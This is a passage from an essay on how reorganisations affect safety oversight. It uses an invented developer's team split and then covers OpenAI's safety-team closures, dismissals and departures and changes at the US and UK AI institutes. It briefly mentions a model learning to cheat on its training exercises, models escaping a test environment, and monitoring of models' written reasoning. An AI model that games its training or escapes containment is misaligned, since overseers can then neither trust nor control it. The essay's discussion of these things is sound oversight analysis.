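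The railways fall somewhere in between. When Tait and Whitehead wrote, railway companies had to use a common European method to assess any significant change, including an organisational one. They judged whether a change was significant by asking how bad a failure could be, how new and complicated the change was, and whether they could monitor and reverse it. If they decided a change wasn't significant, they had to record why.

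### Splitting a team of 30

No source applies Licence Condition 36 to an AI developer, so this example is invented. Larch, an AI developer, has a 30-person evaluation team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. An executive wants to move ten of the testers into each of the research, security and product departments, where they would be closer to the people who can fix what they find. Nobody would lose a job, and each tester would run the same tests as before.

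Larch first draws up a baseline of the team's work.

| Work | Who does it now | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tests | 8 specialists | The same 8, in research |
| Cybersecurity tests | 9 specialists | The same 9, in security |
| Repairing the software that all the tests use | 2 engineers | The same 2, in research |
| Discussing puzzling results | 6 senior testers, every week | 2 in each department, with no meeting |
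| Holding a release | The head of the team | Nobody |

The specialists are all still there, but the reorganisation will have effects the executive didn't intend. The engineers who repair the software will have a new manager, who has no reason to put the security department's broken test ahead of a research deadline. The weekly discussion will end, and so will the right to hold a release, because that right belonged to a post that no longer exists.

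The split also affects informal contact. Of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty people, it puts 300 (69%) in different departments. Most of these pairs may never have needed to talk, but some will consist of a biology tester and the one colleague who recognises a certain kind of odd result. Larch asks every tester whom they consulted in the past month and finds that nearly all of them name the two software engineers.

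Larch then grades the change. In ONR's examples, a change that affects a whole department is in Category 2, and one that involves more than one business unit is in Category 1. Borderline changes go in the higher category, so Larch chooses Category 1. It has no regulator to ask for agreement, so a committee of its board decides whether to approve the change, with advice from an outside reviewer whom the executive did not choose.

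The reviewer asks who will be able to stop a release. The executive suggests that the three heads of department decide together. The reviewer objects that the head of product has a launch target to meet, and the committee gives the right to stop a release to a senior tester who reports directly to the committee. The committee also reserves half of each engineer's week for repairs to the test software and keeps the weekly meeting.

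The committee also considers a smaller change, in which the team stays together and sends someone to work in each department two days a week. This might be enough if the only problem is that findings take too long to reach the people who act on them. The executive replies that testers also need to see new models while researchers are still building them, and the committee decides to try the split in stages.

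The security group moves first, just after a release. In the hidden-fault test described earlier, Larch's cybersecurity testers find 14 of 20 faults before the move. Two months after it, they take the test again with 20 new faults of similar difficulty. Larch has decided in advance to pause if they find fewer than 12.

This rule can go wrong in two ways. If the testers can still find 70% of faults, there is an 11% chance that bad luck will make Larch pause anyway. If their success rate has fallen to 50%, there is a 25% chance that good luck will hide the drop. Larch therefore watches other signs, such as how many tests are waiting for repairs and how many days a serious finding takes to reach the person who can hold a release.

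In this case the testers find 13 faults, but the repair queue has doubled. The two engineers are still in the old team, so their future manager can't have caused the backlog. The security department uses different computers, and every test needs changes before it will run there. Larch delays the other moves by six weeks and hires a third engineer. If it had moved all 30 people at once, three departments would have had the same problem at the same time, possibly just before a launch.

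Larch also keeps the old head's post open for six months so that it can reunite the team without finding a new leader. After a year, the reviewer returns to check whether findings now reach the right people sooner, which was the purpose of the split. The reviewer also looks at what else has changed. If the senior tester has left and the time between releases has halved, the arrangement the committee approved may no longer exist in practice.

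### Paperwork, delay and thin evidence

A procedure like this takes time that the testers could spend on tests. Suppose the assessment and review take ten weeks of one person's work. Even if all of that time came from the 30 testers, Larch would lose about 8% of one month's testing, or 8 point-months on the scale used earlier. If the split also starts a month late, and would eventually have improved performance by 10 points, Larch loses another 10 point-months. The restructuring in the earlier example lost 80 point-months during the transition, so the procedure would make up for the 18 point-months if it reduced that loss by a little under a quarter.

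The same effort would be wasted on a minor change, which is why changes are graded. A Category 4 change may need only a short entry in a register. Speed also matters more when the present arrangement is dangerous, for example because the head of testing holds back reports. ONR allows temporary changes with a fixed length and a plan for ending them, so Larch could appoint an acting head at once and assess the permanent arrangement afterwards.

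ONR makes some allowance for companies building their first nuclear plant. It accepts that they may not get their structure right first time and wants their procedures to be flexible enough not to obstruct growth. But it expects them to show, usually for about 12 months before they get a licence, that they can control their own changes. This approach is relevant to young AI developers, which might object that they change too quickly for such rules.

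A more serious worry is that people will fill in the forms without thinking. Tait and Whitehead warn that when money is short, managers may come to see the procedure as an obstacle and treat it as a "box-ticking" exercise, which leads to shortcuts and salami slicing. The Nimrod team passed its audits while its safety case was wrong, so good records can prove little. Larch's hidden faults offer some protection against this, because the testers can't pass just by having the right documents.

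There is also little evidence that management of organisational change prevents accidents. Its supporters mostly point to disasters that followed careless reorganisations. In 1998, an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia killed two people. Esso had moved experienced engineers off the site to save money and changed the supervisors' roles, without properly assessing the risks. At a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, a restructuring left a small crew with more work and new night shifts, and the crew then lost its most experienced member to ill health. In 1999, workers there poured far too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction.

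These cases show that reorganisations can remove people whose knowledge matters. They don't show how often that leads to an accident, because reorganisations that aren't followed by one rarely become case studies. Comparing accident rates at British nuclear and chemical sites wouldn't settle the question either, because major accidents are rare at both and the two industries differ in much more than their rules on reorganisation. Comparing changes in maintenance backlogs, overtime and near misses after similar reorganisations in each industry would be more informative.

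Until someone does that, the best argument for the procedure is that it can find some problems without any statistics. Larch used a five-row table to discover that nobody would be able to hold a release. It is less certain that Larch would act on the discovery. A nuclear company needs ONR's consent to alter the parts of its procedure that ONR has approved, and ONR can order it to halt a reorganisation, though ONR expects to do so rarely. A developer that has only its own rules could drop them as soon as they became inconvenient. Larch's board could make that harder by publishing the procedure and promising to announce any exception before the reorganisation begins.

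## AI developers: dedicated safety teams, merged teams and departures

Outsiders usually hear about an AI developer's reorganisation only after it has happened, so they can't ask in advance who would be able to stop a release. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, and Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. Saachi Jain took over as interim head. According to The Next Web, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety.

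The merger revived a dispute about whether safety staff should work inside research or in a team of their own. Some of the evidence on this question comes from AI developers themselves, rather than from newspapers or armies. It is mostly news reports, company statements and accounts from people who left, so it shows what changed more clearly than whether safety performance improved or declined.

### The case for putting safety staff inside research

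Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's reason in a memo to staff. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. To show that a merger makes models safer, the argument needs four premises:

1. Researchers make many of the choices that determine how dangerous a model is long before its launch.
2. A separate safety team hears about those choices late.
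3. Safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about them in time to change them.
4. They will press a serious concern even if it delays their own manager's project.

Suppose Larch trains a model for 12 weeks. A tester who sits with the researchers notices in week 3 that the model has learned to cheat on its exercises. The researchers correct the exercises and repeat three weeks of training. If a separate team finds the cheating in week 12, it has to ask the researchers to repeat all 12 weeks, and they are much more likely to refuse.

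OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before training continues. People who see only the finished model could hardly write that documentation, so the premise that early choices matter has become easier to defend.

The premise about pressing a concern is the weak one, and Chen's stated reason doesn't address it. A tester may hear about a danger in week 3 because she works for someone who doesn't want to know about it.

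### The case for a dedicated team

Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. Their case also has four premises:

1. A serious finding costs the people who are building the model time or money.
2. Testers whose manager bears that cost will sometimes soften a finding or raise it too late.
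3. Somebody has to consider all the dangers together.
4. If one team is responsible, the board and the public know whom to question when something goes wrong.

People can easily underrate the need to consider dangers together. Suppose three specialists assess a model's abilities, one for cybersecurity, one for biology and one for self-improvement, and each accepts a 5% chance of having missed something serious. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one has missed something serious is about 14%. All three could approve the model even if none of them would accept a 14% risk.

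This argument also omits the possibility that nobody acts on a team's findings, even if the team is independent, sees every risk and has a named leader.

A developer could partly reconcile the two positions by placing testers in research groups but giving them a separate budget, like that of NASA's technical authority, and the right to appeal to the board. News reports of OpenAI's merger mention no new protection of this kind for individual testers.

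### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has closed or dispersed several safety teams since 2024.

| Date | Change | What happened to the people or the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closed | Some staff moved to other teams and continued similar projects |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closed | Other departments absorbed it |
| By April 2025 | Preparedness changed heads for the second time | Several teams shared the work |
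| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closed after 16 months | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Safety merged with research | Safety teams reported to Glaese |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness reportedly disbanded, which OpenAI denies | Specialists in each subject reported to Jain |

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best test of whether a dedicated team is enough. The company announced it in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, led the team. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the work. The team therefore had most of what the critics of embedding ask for.

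According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that the team received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, a tenth or less of the pledge. OpenAI has said that the pledge was for research on aligning superintelligence in general, not for this one team. That may explain part of the gap, but the team still lacked the computing power it needed, despite its separate name and famous leader. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute".

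By Leike's account, the shortage began before he and Sutskever resigned, after which OpenAI dissolved the team. Nothing suggests that the company closed it because researchers elsewhere had found a better way to do the work, so the closure isn't evidence for embedding either.

Salib (2024), a law professor, drew a much stronger conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He argued that OpenAI offered people who feared AI the best models to study, plenty of money and a good position from which to raise the alarm, so they would leave only if they had concluded that the company no longer supported their work. He thought it implausible that the work had simply become unnecessary, because both leaders could then have moved to equally prestigious jobs making models more capable. He also thought ten months was far too short a time for an honest change of mind about the danger to justify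 disbanding the team.

The argument shows that the departures were bad news, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had abandoned safety. People also leave because they quarrelled with colleagues or lost an internal struggle, and OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, only six months earlier. A company can also close a team that has lost both its leaders and continue its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team that April, said that some of Superalignment's remaining staff were still allowed to work on similar projects.

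Kokotajlo also gave the only figure for how many people had left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained. He said people had been "individually giving up" and had not coordinated their departures. The figure is a former employee's estimate, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

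OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. Brundage used "readiness" to mean roughly the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer had this ability. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

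The Preparedness team kept its name for longer but lost its leaders. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who considered Mądry the only person in a safety role with any real power. If that is right, reassigning him weakened OpenAI's safety work more than a change to the organisation chart would have.

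In most of these cases, the change came when a leader left or moved. This is a sign of fragility, because a team that depends so heavily on its founder has no tested successor. The changes also don't fit Nickerson and Zenger's case for switching back and forth between structures, because OpenAI kept moving work out of separate teams and into larger ones, even though it created new teams along the way.

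The teams' results are also hard to judge because neither team lasted long. In the earlier invented example, a restructuring took 18 months to make up for its transition loss. Superalignment lasted less than a year and Mission Alignment lasted 16 months. Real break-even times are unknown, but neither team had long to build working habits and then benefit from them.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face, in which its models had got out of a test environment. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month, some weeks after the incident, so the disbanding can't have caused it.

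It is less clear how the merger with research relates to the incident. The Next Web's article on the merger discusses the outside pressures on OpenAI, including an investigation by 42 state attorneys general, but doesn't mention the incident. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the merger came before the incident was public.

The incident might have led to the reported split if, for instance, managers decided that specialists should sit closer to the researchers running the tests. But the split could also have been the next step in a merger managers had already planned. The company described it as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, according to Constantin. No public document shows which explanation is right.

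"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, and that they all reported to Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* had reported that senior people in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and it did not withdraw that report.

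In both accounts, specialists lead the work on each subject, and apparently nobody lost a job. The accounts differ on whether people who work in different teams but report to the same executive still form a team.

Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now saw the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. That meets the demand for a named owner, which OpenAI had not provided before. It only partly meets the demand for an overview, because one executive with many other duties can't compare results in as much detail as a group that meets every week. The change may also have been smaller than the headlines implied. A spokesperson told Obsolete as early as April 2025 that OpenAI had spread its preparedness work across teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

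OpenAI put substantial resources into safety in the month after it supposedly broke up a safety team, which is some evidence that its safety function still had influence. On 7 August, about a week after the reported split, it said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. Eleven days later, OpenAI described how it was securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, by Constantin's account.

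That counts against the view that merged safety teams can't slow anything down, but it was an easy test. After an embarrassing incident, with regulators and investors watching, carrying on as normal might have hurt the company more than pausing did. The old team may also have designed the tests that produced the evidence about Astra. Stronger evidence would be a safety finding that delayed a profitable launch when few people outside the company would have noticed if it had ignored the finding.

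### Three dismissals and a resignation

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the summer's incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

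OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, in part, from one another's. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable,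 and the researchers wrote in a joint letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

The letter also denies that the three people leaked concerns about monitoring Astra to a news site. It expresses fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

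An outsider can't tell who is right. A safety team has to enforce confidentiality rules because it handles information that could help an attacker, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish what it found. But an outside investigation is worth little if the insiders who help it fear for their jobs. The dismissals can't have prevented METR's review, since METR published its report in late August, before they became public, but they could still affect the next review.

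The dismissals' effect on remaining staff may also depend little on the real reason for them. If OpenAI dismissed the three for misconduct unrelated to safety, but their colleagues believe it punished them for talking to METR, those colleagues will still be more careful about what they tell outsiders. The Antwerp researchers found this kind of defensive silence in public agencies after repeated reforms. At OpenAI, the evidence for it so far is what the three said about their former colleagues' mood. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by showing its evidence in confidence to an independent reviewer and stating publicly how much access METR will have next time.

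David Robinson resigned from OpenAI with a different complaint. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and said again in a radio interview that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

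Five days before the essay, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to build safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but warned that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. Robinson and his former employer both admire these industries, but they disagree about whether OpenAI's habits allow it to follow their example.

If Robinson is right, moving teams around won't help much, because testers who have three days before a launch are short of time whether they report to research or directly to the board. This is one person's account, but few people saw as many launches from the inside. OpenAI also lost some of its organisational memory when he left, and the next few safety reports may show how much of his knowledge it kept.

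### Reports and testing before and after

Published reports and testing times give a rough check on these stories.

| Change at OpenAI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closures and departures in 2024 | Testers had six months for GPT-4 | Testers had days for new models by April 2025, and GPT-4.1 had no safety report |
| New framework and advisory group, spring 2025 | METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 | METR had three weeks with GPT-5 |
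| Merger with research, July 2026 | SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 | OpenAI slowed Astra, and METR investigated the summer's incident |

OpenAI's record after 2024 looks bad. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year, it had released Deep Research, its web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which did describe it as a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's update to its Preparedness Framework but pointed out that the new version quietly dropped a promise to test models after fine-tuning them for risky subjects such as bioengineering. That test matters because an attacker might fine-tune a model in the same way. OpenAI said its safety practices remained rigorous and called descriptions of reduced testing unfair.

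The team closures may not have caused this, though. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report that spring, and OpenAI's closures had no effect on Google's staff. Competition could have hurried both companies. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI also began to release models much more often, which leaves less time to test each one, whoever does the testing.

The comparison for 2025 suggests the opposite. In the months before Obsolete's article, OpenAI had brought its safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group. METR then had three times as long to test GPT-5 as it had for GPT-4.5. The new arrangement may not explain the difference, because GPT-5 was a more important release and a company might allow more time for that reason alone. Two test periods are also far too few to show a trend.

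For 2026, the table compares two different kinds of work. SecureBio tested a model before its release, whereas METR investigated something that had already gone wrong. A company can learn a great deal from an investigation, but the investigation doesn't show that the next model will be tested for longer.

These comparisons fit neither position well. On the few measures that outsiders can see, performance seems to have fallen after one round of dispersal and held up or improved after two others. This could be because time, computing power and senior managers' attention mattered more than which team the testers were in, or because the measures were too crude to detect an effect.

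### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Former OpenAI employees, many of them safety staff, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is now one of the largest AI developers, and it has grown so fast that most of its staff must have joined recently and must have few experienced colleagues. There is no regular public count of how many people at Anthropic or its rivals work on safety.

Anthropic has not closed a series of teams as OpenAI has, but some of the same warning signs have appeared there. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only briefly and was reportedly excluded from testing Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model. Weaker promises and short tests can evidently occur without a merger of safety and research.

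One argument for letting a developer drop a promise to pause even if its rivals do not is that the world may then get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any release as long as one competitor was reckless. Dropping the promise also means that safety staff can no longer point to a written commitment and ask their managers to keep it.

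In November Anthropic made a smaller promise. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Amodei acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed elsewhere in his essay. The delay would still give human researchers, whether or not they belonged to a safety team, time to study a model before Anthropic used it to help build the next one. Outsiders will be able to verify the delay only if Anthropic publishes when it finishes training each model and when it starts using it.

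Researchers have also left Anthropic in protest. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported resignations at both Anthropic and OpenAI within a week in early 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. If the structure of safety teams were the main reason people left, Anthropic should have had far fewer of these resignations. But a few well-publicised cases can't show how often people leave either company, and some people who are worried about AI in general will leave any company that builds it.

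In April 2023, Google combined its Brain research group with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, a larger change than any of OpenAI's. Two years later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without an accompanying report. So much else had changed by then, including the speed of the competition with OpenAI, that blaming the merger for the missing report would be a guess.

Meta tried embedding early, when it broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into its generative AI group. Meta and xAI disclose less, which makes it harder to draw conclusions. For example, xAI's fall in the Future of Life Institute's index coincided with its failure to answer the institute's survey, so the fall could reflect worse safety work, less openness or both.

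### What the public record leaves out

The public record is probably biased against embedding safety staff in research teams. If a tester at Larch persuades a researcher to change a training run in week 3, nobody outside the company hears about it, and the tester may not write it down. But the delay may make the news if a separate safety team blocks a launch. A merger could therefore prevent more harm than a separate team would, yet leave less evidence of it.

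Failures are also hard to see when safety staff are embedded in other teams. If a manager talks a tester out of a concern in conversation, there may be no written record. Outsiders would need to know how many serious concerns staff raised, how long each took to reach someone who could delay a launch, and how often that person overruled the staff. OpenAI and its rivals don't regularly publish these figures. A developer could release them annually without revealing anything dangerous about its models.

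Public accounts of restructuring overrepresent dissatisfied staff, who are more likely to leave and freer to talk once they have left. Those who stay and think the new arrangement works better rarely have a reason to write about it in a newspaper. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, from August 2026, called Chloé Bakalar the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave. Readers can't tell whether that string is unusually long without knowing how many safety leaders there were, or how quickly comparable staff leave other technology companies.

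But the sample can also be biased the other way. OpenAI's exit agreements used to forbid departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI stopped enforcing that rule only in May 2024, after public criticism. Someone who knows of a serious problem may still have to keep the technical details confidential, and a complaint without details is easy to dismiss. One former employee told Obsolete that even insiders found it hard to learn what the company had promised on safety or who was carrying it out. If so, some of the missing evidence may never have been gathered in one place.

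### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit.

One argument for leaving is that safety work can help a company move faster. Leike, for example, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. The method was meant to make models do what people want, and it also made them useful as chatbots. Someone who thinks developers are going too fast may not want to improve their products. A respected safety researcher also gives the company credibility, which she can withdraw by resigning.

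In favour of staying, Salib argues that safety staff at a leading developer can study models that nobody outside has seen and may be the first to notice a dangerous one. Goldman adds that people working on the long-term dangers of AI invented some of the best methods for controlling today's models. If they had all left years ago, those models might be harder to control.

How much one person's decision to leave matters depends on who would replace her and whether managers act on her reports. Suppose a tester at Larch finds ten serious faults a year and her replacement would find seven. If managers fix 80% of the faults that testers report, her departure leaves 2.4 more faults unfixed each year. If they fix 10%, it leaves 0.3 more. She should therefore check what happened to her last ten reports before she decides. If the company ignores its testers, her leaving does little harm, and she may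 achieve more by explaining why she left than by staying.

This calculation assumes she acts alone, but departures also affect the people who remain. Kokotajlo warned that majority opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company. Suppose that 12 of 30 safety staff would object to a rushed launch, and that 14 of the 30 leave, including ten of the objectors. The share who would object falls from 40% to 12.5%, or two of the remaining 16, and those two may decide to keep quiet. The company most needs to hear objections from the people most likely to follow Bengio's advice.

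Staff can also stay and act together. Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand" after the dismissals. OpenAI's employees have had great influence when they acted together. In November 2023 more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. But they were defending a popular chief executive, and it is uncertain how many would risk their jobs or valuable shares over a disputed safety test.

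The effect of departures also depends on where people go. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and then to Thinking Machines Lab, a new developer founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems before Heidecke, joined Thinking Machines too. OpenAI lost their knowledge, but the field kept it, and a rival may use it well. If such people followed Bengio's advice, they would instead work somewhere that doesn't build frontier models, such as METR or a government institute. They would be independent of the developers' managers but would still rely on the developers for access to unreleased models.

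## Government institutes: new names, mandates and directors

A safety researcher who leaves a developer for a government institute answers to politicians instead of people who want to sell the model. Britain and the United States each created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both governments have since changed their institute's name, leaders and tasks. The two institutes do similar work and have tested some of the same models, so they make a better comparison than most pairs of organisations in this field, though two is a small sample.

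| Date | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | Taskforce, then AI Safety Institute |
| 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) | AI Security Institute (February), with an interim director by the autumn |
| April 2026 | One director out within days, another in | |
| June 2026 | Reported order to stop publishing evaluations | |
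| July 2026 | Director resigns and the head of NIST steps in | Move from the science department to the Cabinet Office |
| August–September 2026 | | New director, and the chief technology officer steps back |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | £120 million in extra funding |

### Two renamings and three directors in Washington

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST. Stanciuc considers the change more than cosmetic because it moved the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The institute had a second new name by early November 2026, following President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page older than the institute, had its present title by 30 September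 2026.

So far the second renaming has changed the institute's vocabulary more than its work. Under the new name, it has published draft guidance on measuring "SI-driven uplift" (how much a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't) and advice on handling incidents during training and testing, both of which it could have written under either of its old names.

The changes of director were more disruptive. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and then dropped him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, in part because of its hostility to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that he was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead.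 Either way, Burns had no time to change anything, so his removal can't have disrupted the testing much, but it may do more harm to recruitment. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for a handful of developers, and they have now seen that they can lose a post over the government's quarrel with a former employer.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he became CAISI director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he had resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim. That makes his exit look less like a crisis, but it also means the institute spent three months under someone who didn't expect to stay. Arvind Raman, who had headed NIST for only three weeks, also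 became CAISI's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News found nearly four months later that it still hadn't.

A temporary head can keep the tests running, but will find it harder to assure a developer about what will happen to its confidential information next year, or to persuade a specialist to take a job without knowing who the next boss will be.

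### What the American institute stopped publishing

The reported order to stop publishing evaluations came in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, describes it as a pause while officials carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to the White House that the executive order instructed the treasury secretary and the heads of two national security agencies. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), argued that publishing would help America keep its competitive edge.

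The institute still published some assessments, though. NIST lists an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the British and American institutes carried out together in July, and one of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, that came out in August. The pause may therefore cover only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for foreign ones.

Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration itself had told the institute to study both in its AI Action Plan. Counting the institute's reports would not reveal any such narrowing.

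Testing seems to have continued through the first part of the turmoil. Shortly before Fall resigned, two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as it always had. It still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. ABC News has since reported departures, without saying how many.

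### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a story ABC News carried in November. Some critics fear the administration could then alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

Suppose testers find that a new American model can take over the controls of a water plant. They tell the White House office, which also wants to keep the developer in a voluntary safety pact. Someone there asks them to recheck the result before it goes any further, and a month passes. Nobody has overruled the testers or put anything in writing. If the institute isn't publishing reports on American models, nobody outside will learn of the delay. Next time, the testers may repeat the check without being asked, since repeated reform tends to make public bodies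 more attentive to political signals.

Supporters of closer ties reply that the institute could gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of June 2026 give this argument some force, because an institute's independence does little to protect people if decision-makers ignore its findings. The institute seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before the government took them off the market, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results had little influence on it.

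Reporting to the White House could get the institute's findings heard there, but it could also let the White House censor them. Whether the change strengthens or weakens the institute depends on whether it can publish findings the White House dislikes. If the June order still applies to American models, it can't, so for now the threat to its independence is more concrete than the promised benefits. The change had brought no extra money by November.

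The arrangement's informality makes matters worse because there are no formal terms that Congress could ask to see. Influence that depends on an understanding with one office can also vanish when the president gives the subject to another. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), four officials lead it and it has no legal authority.

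Congress has considered a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the institute's tasks into law and raise its budget to $20 million, according to Transformer. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. Some members have discussed sending it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Moving the institute would be another restructuring, with its own transition loss. Writing its existing tasks into law would make the institute harder to sideline and leave its working relationships intact.

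### Three names and one chair in London

The British institute began in June 2023 as a taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at a summit that November. Its parent until 2026 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The investor Ian Hogarth chaired the institute under each of its names, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025).

Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the name "AI Security Institute" better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, but he also announced a new team to work on criminal misuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was disappointed. AI Now Institute's *AI Now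 Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the AI Security Institute's partnership with a defence ministry laboratory as part of a turn towards the military.

The AI Security Institute has worked on more than weapons and crime since it was renamed. It has published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and it lists research on human influence, loss of control and society's resilience among its work. Any shift in its priorities towards defence was gradual.

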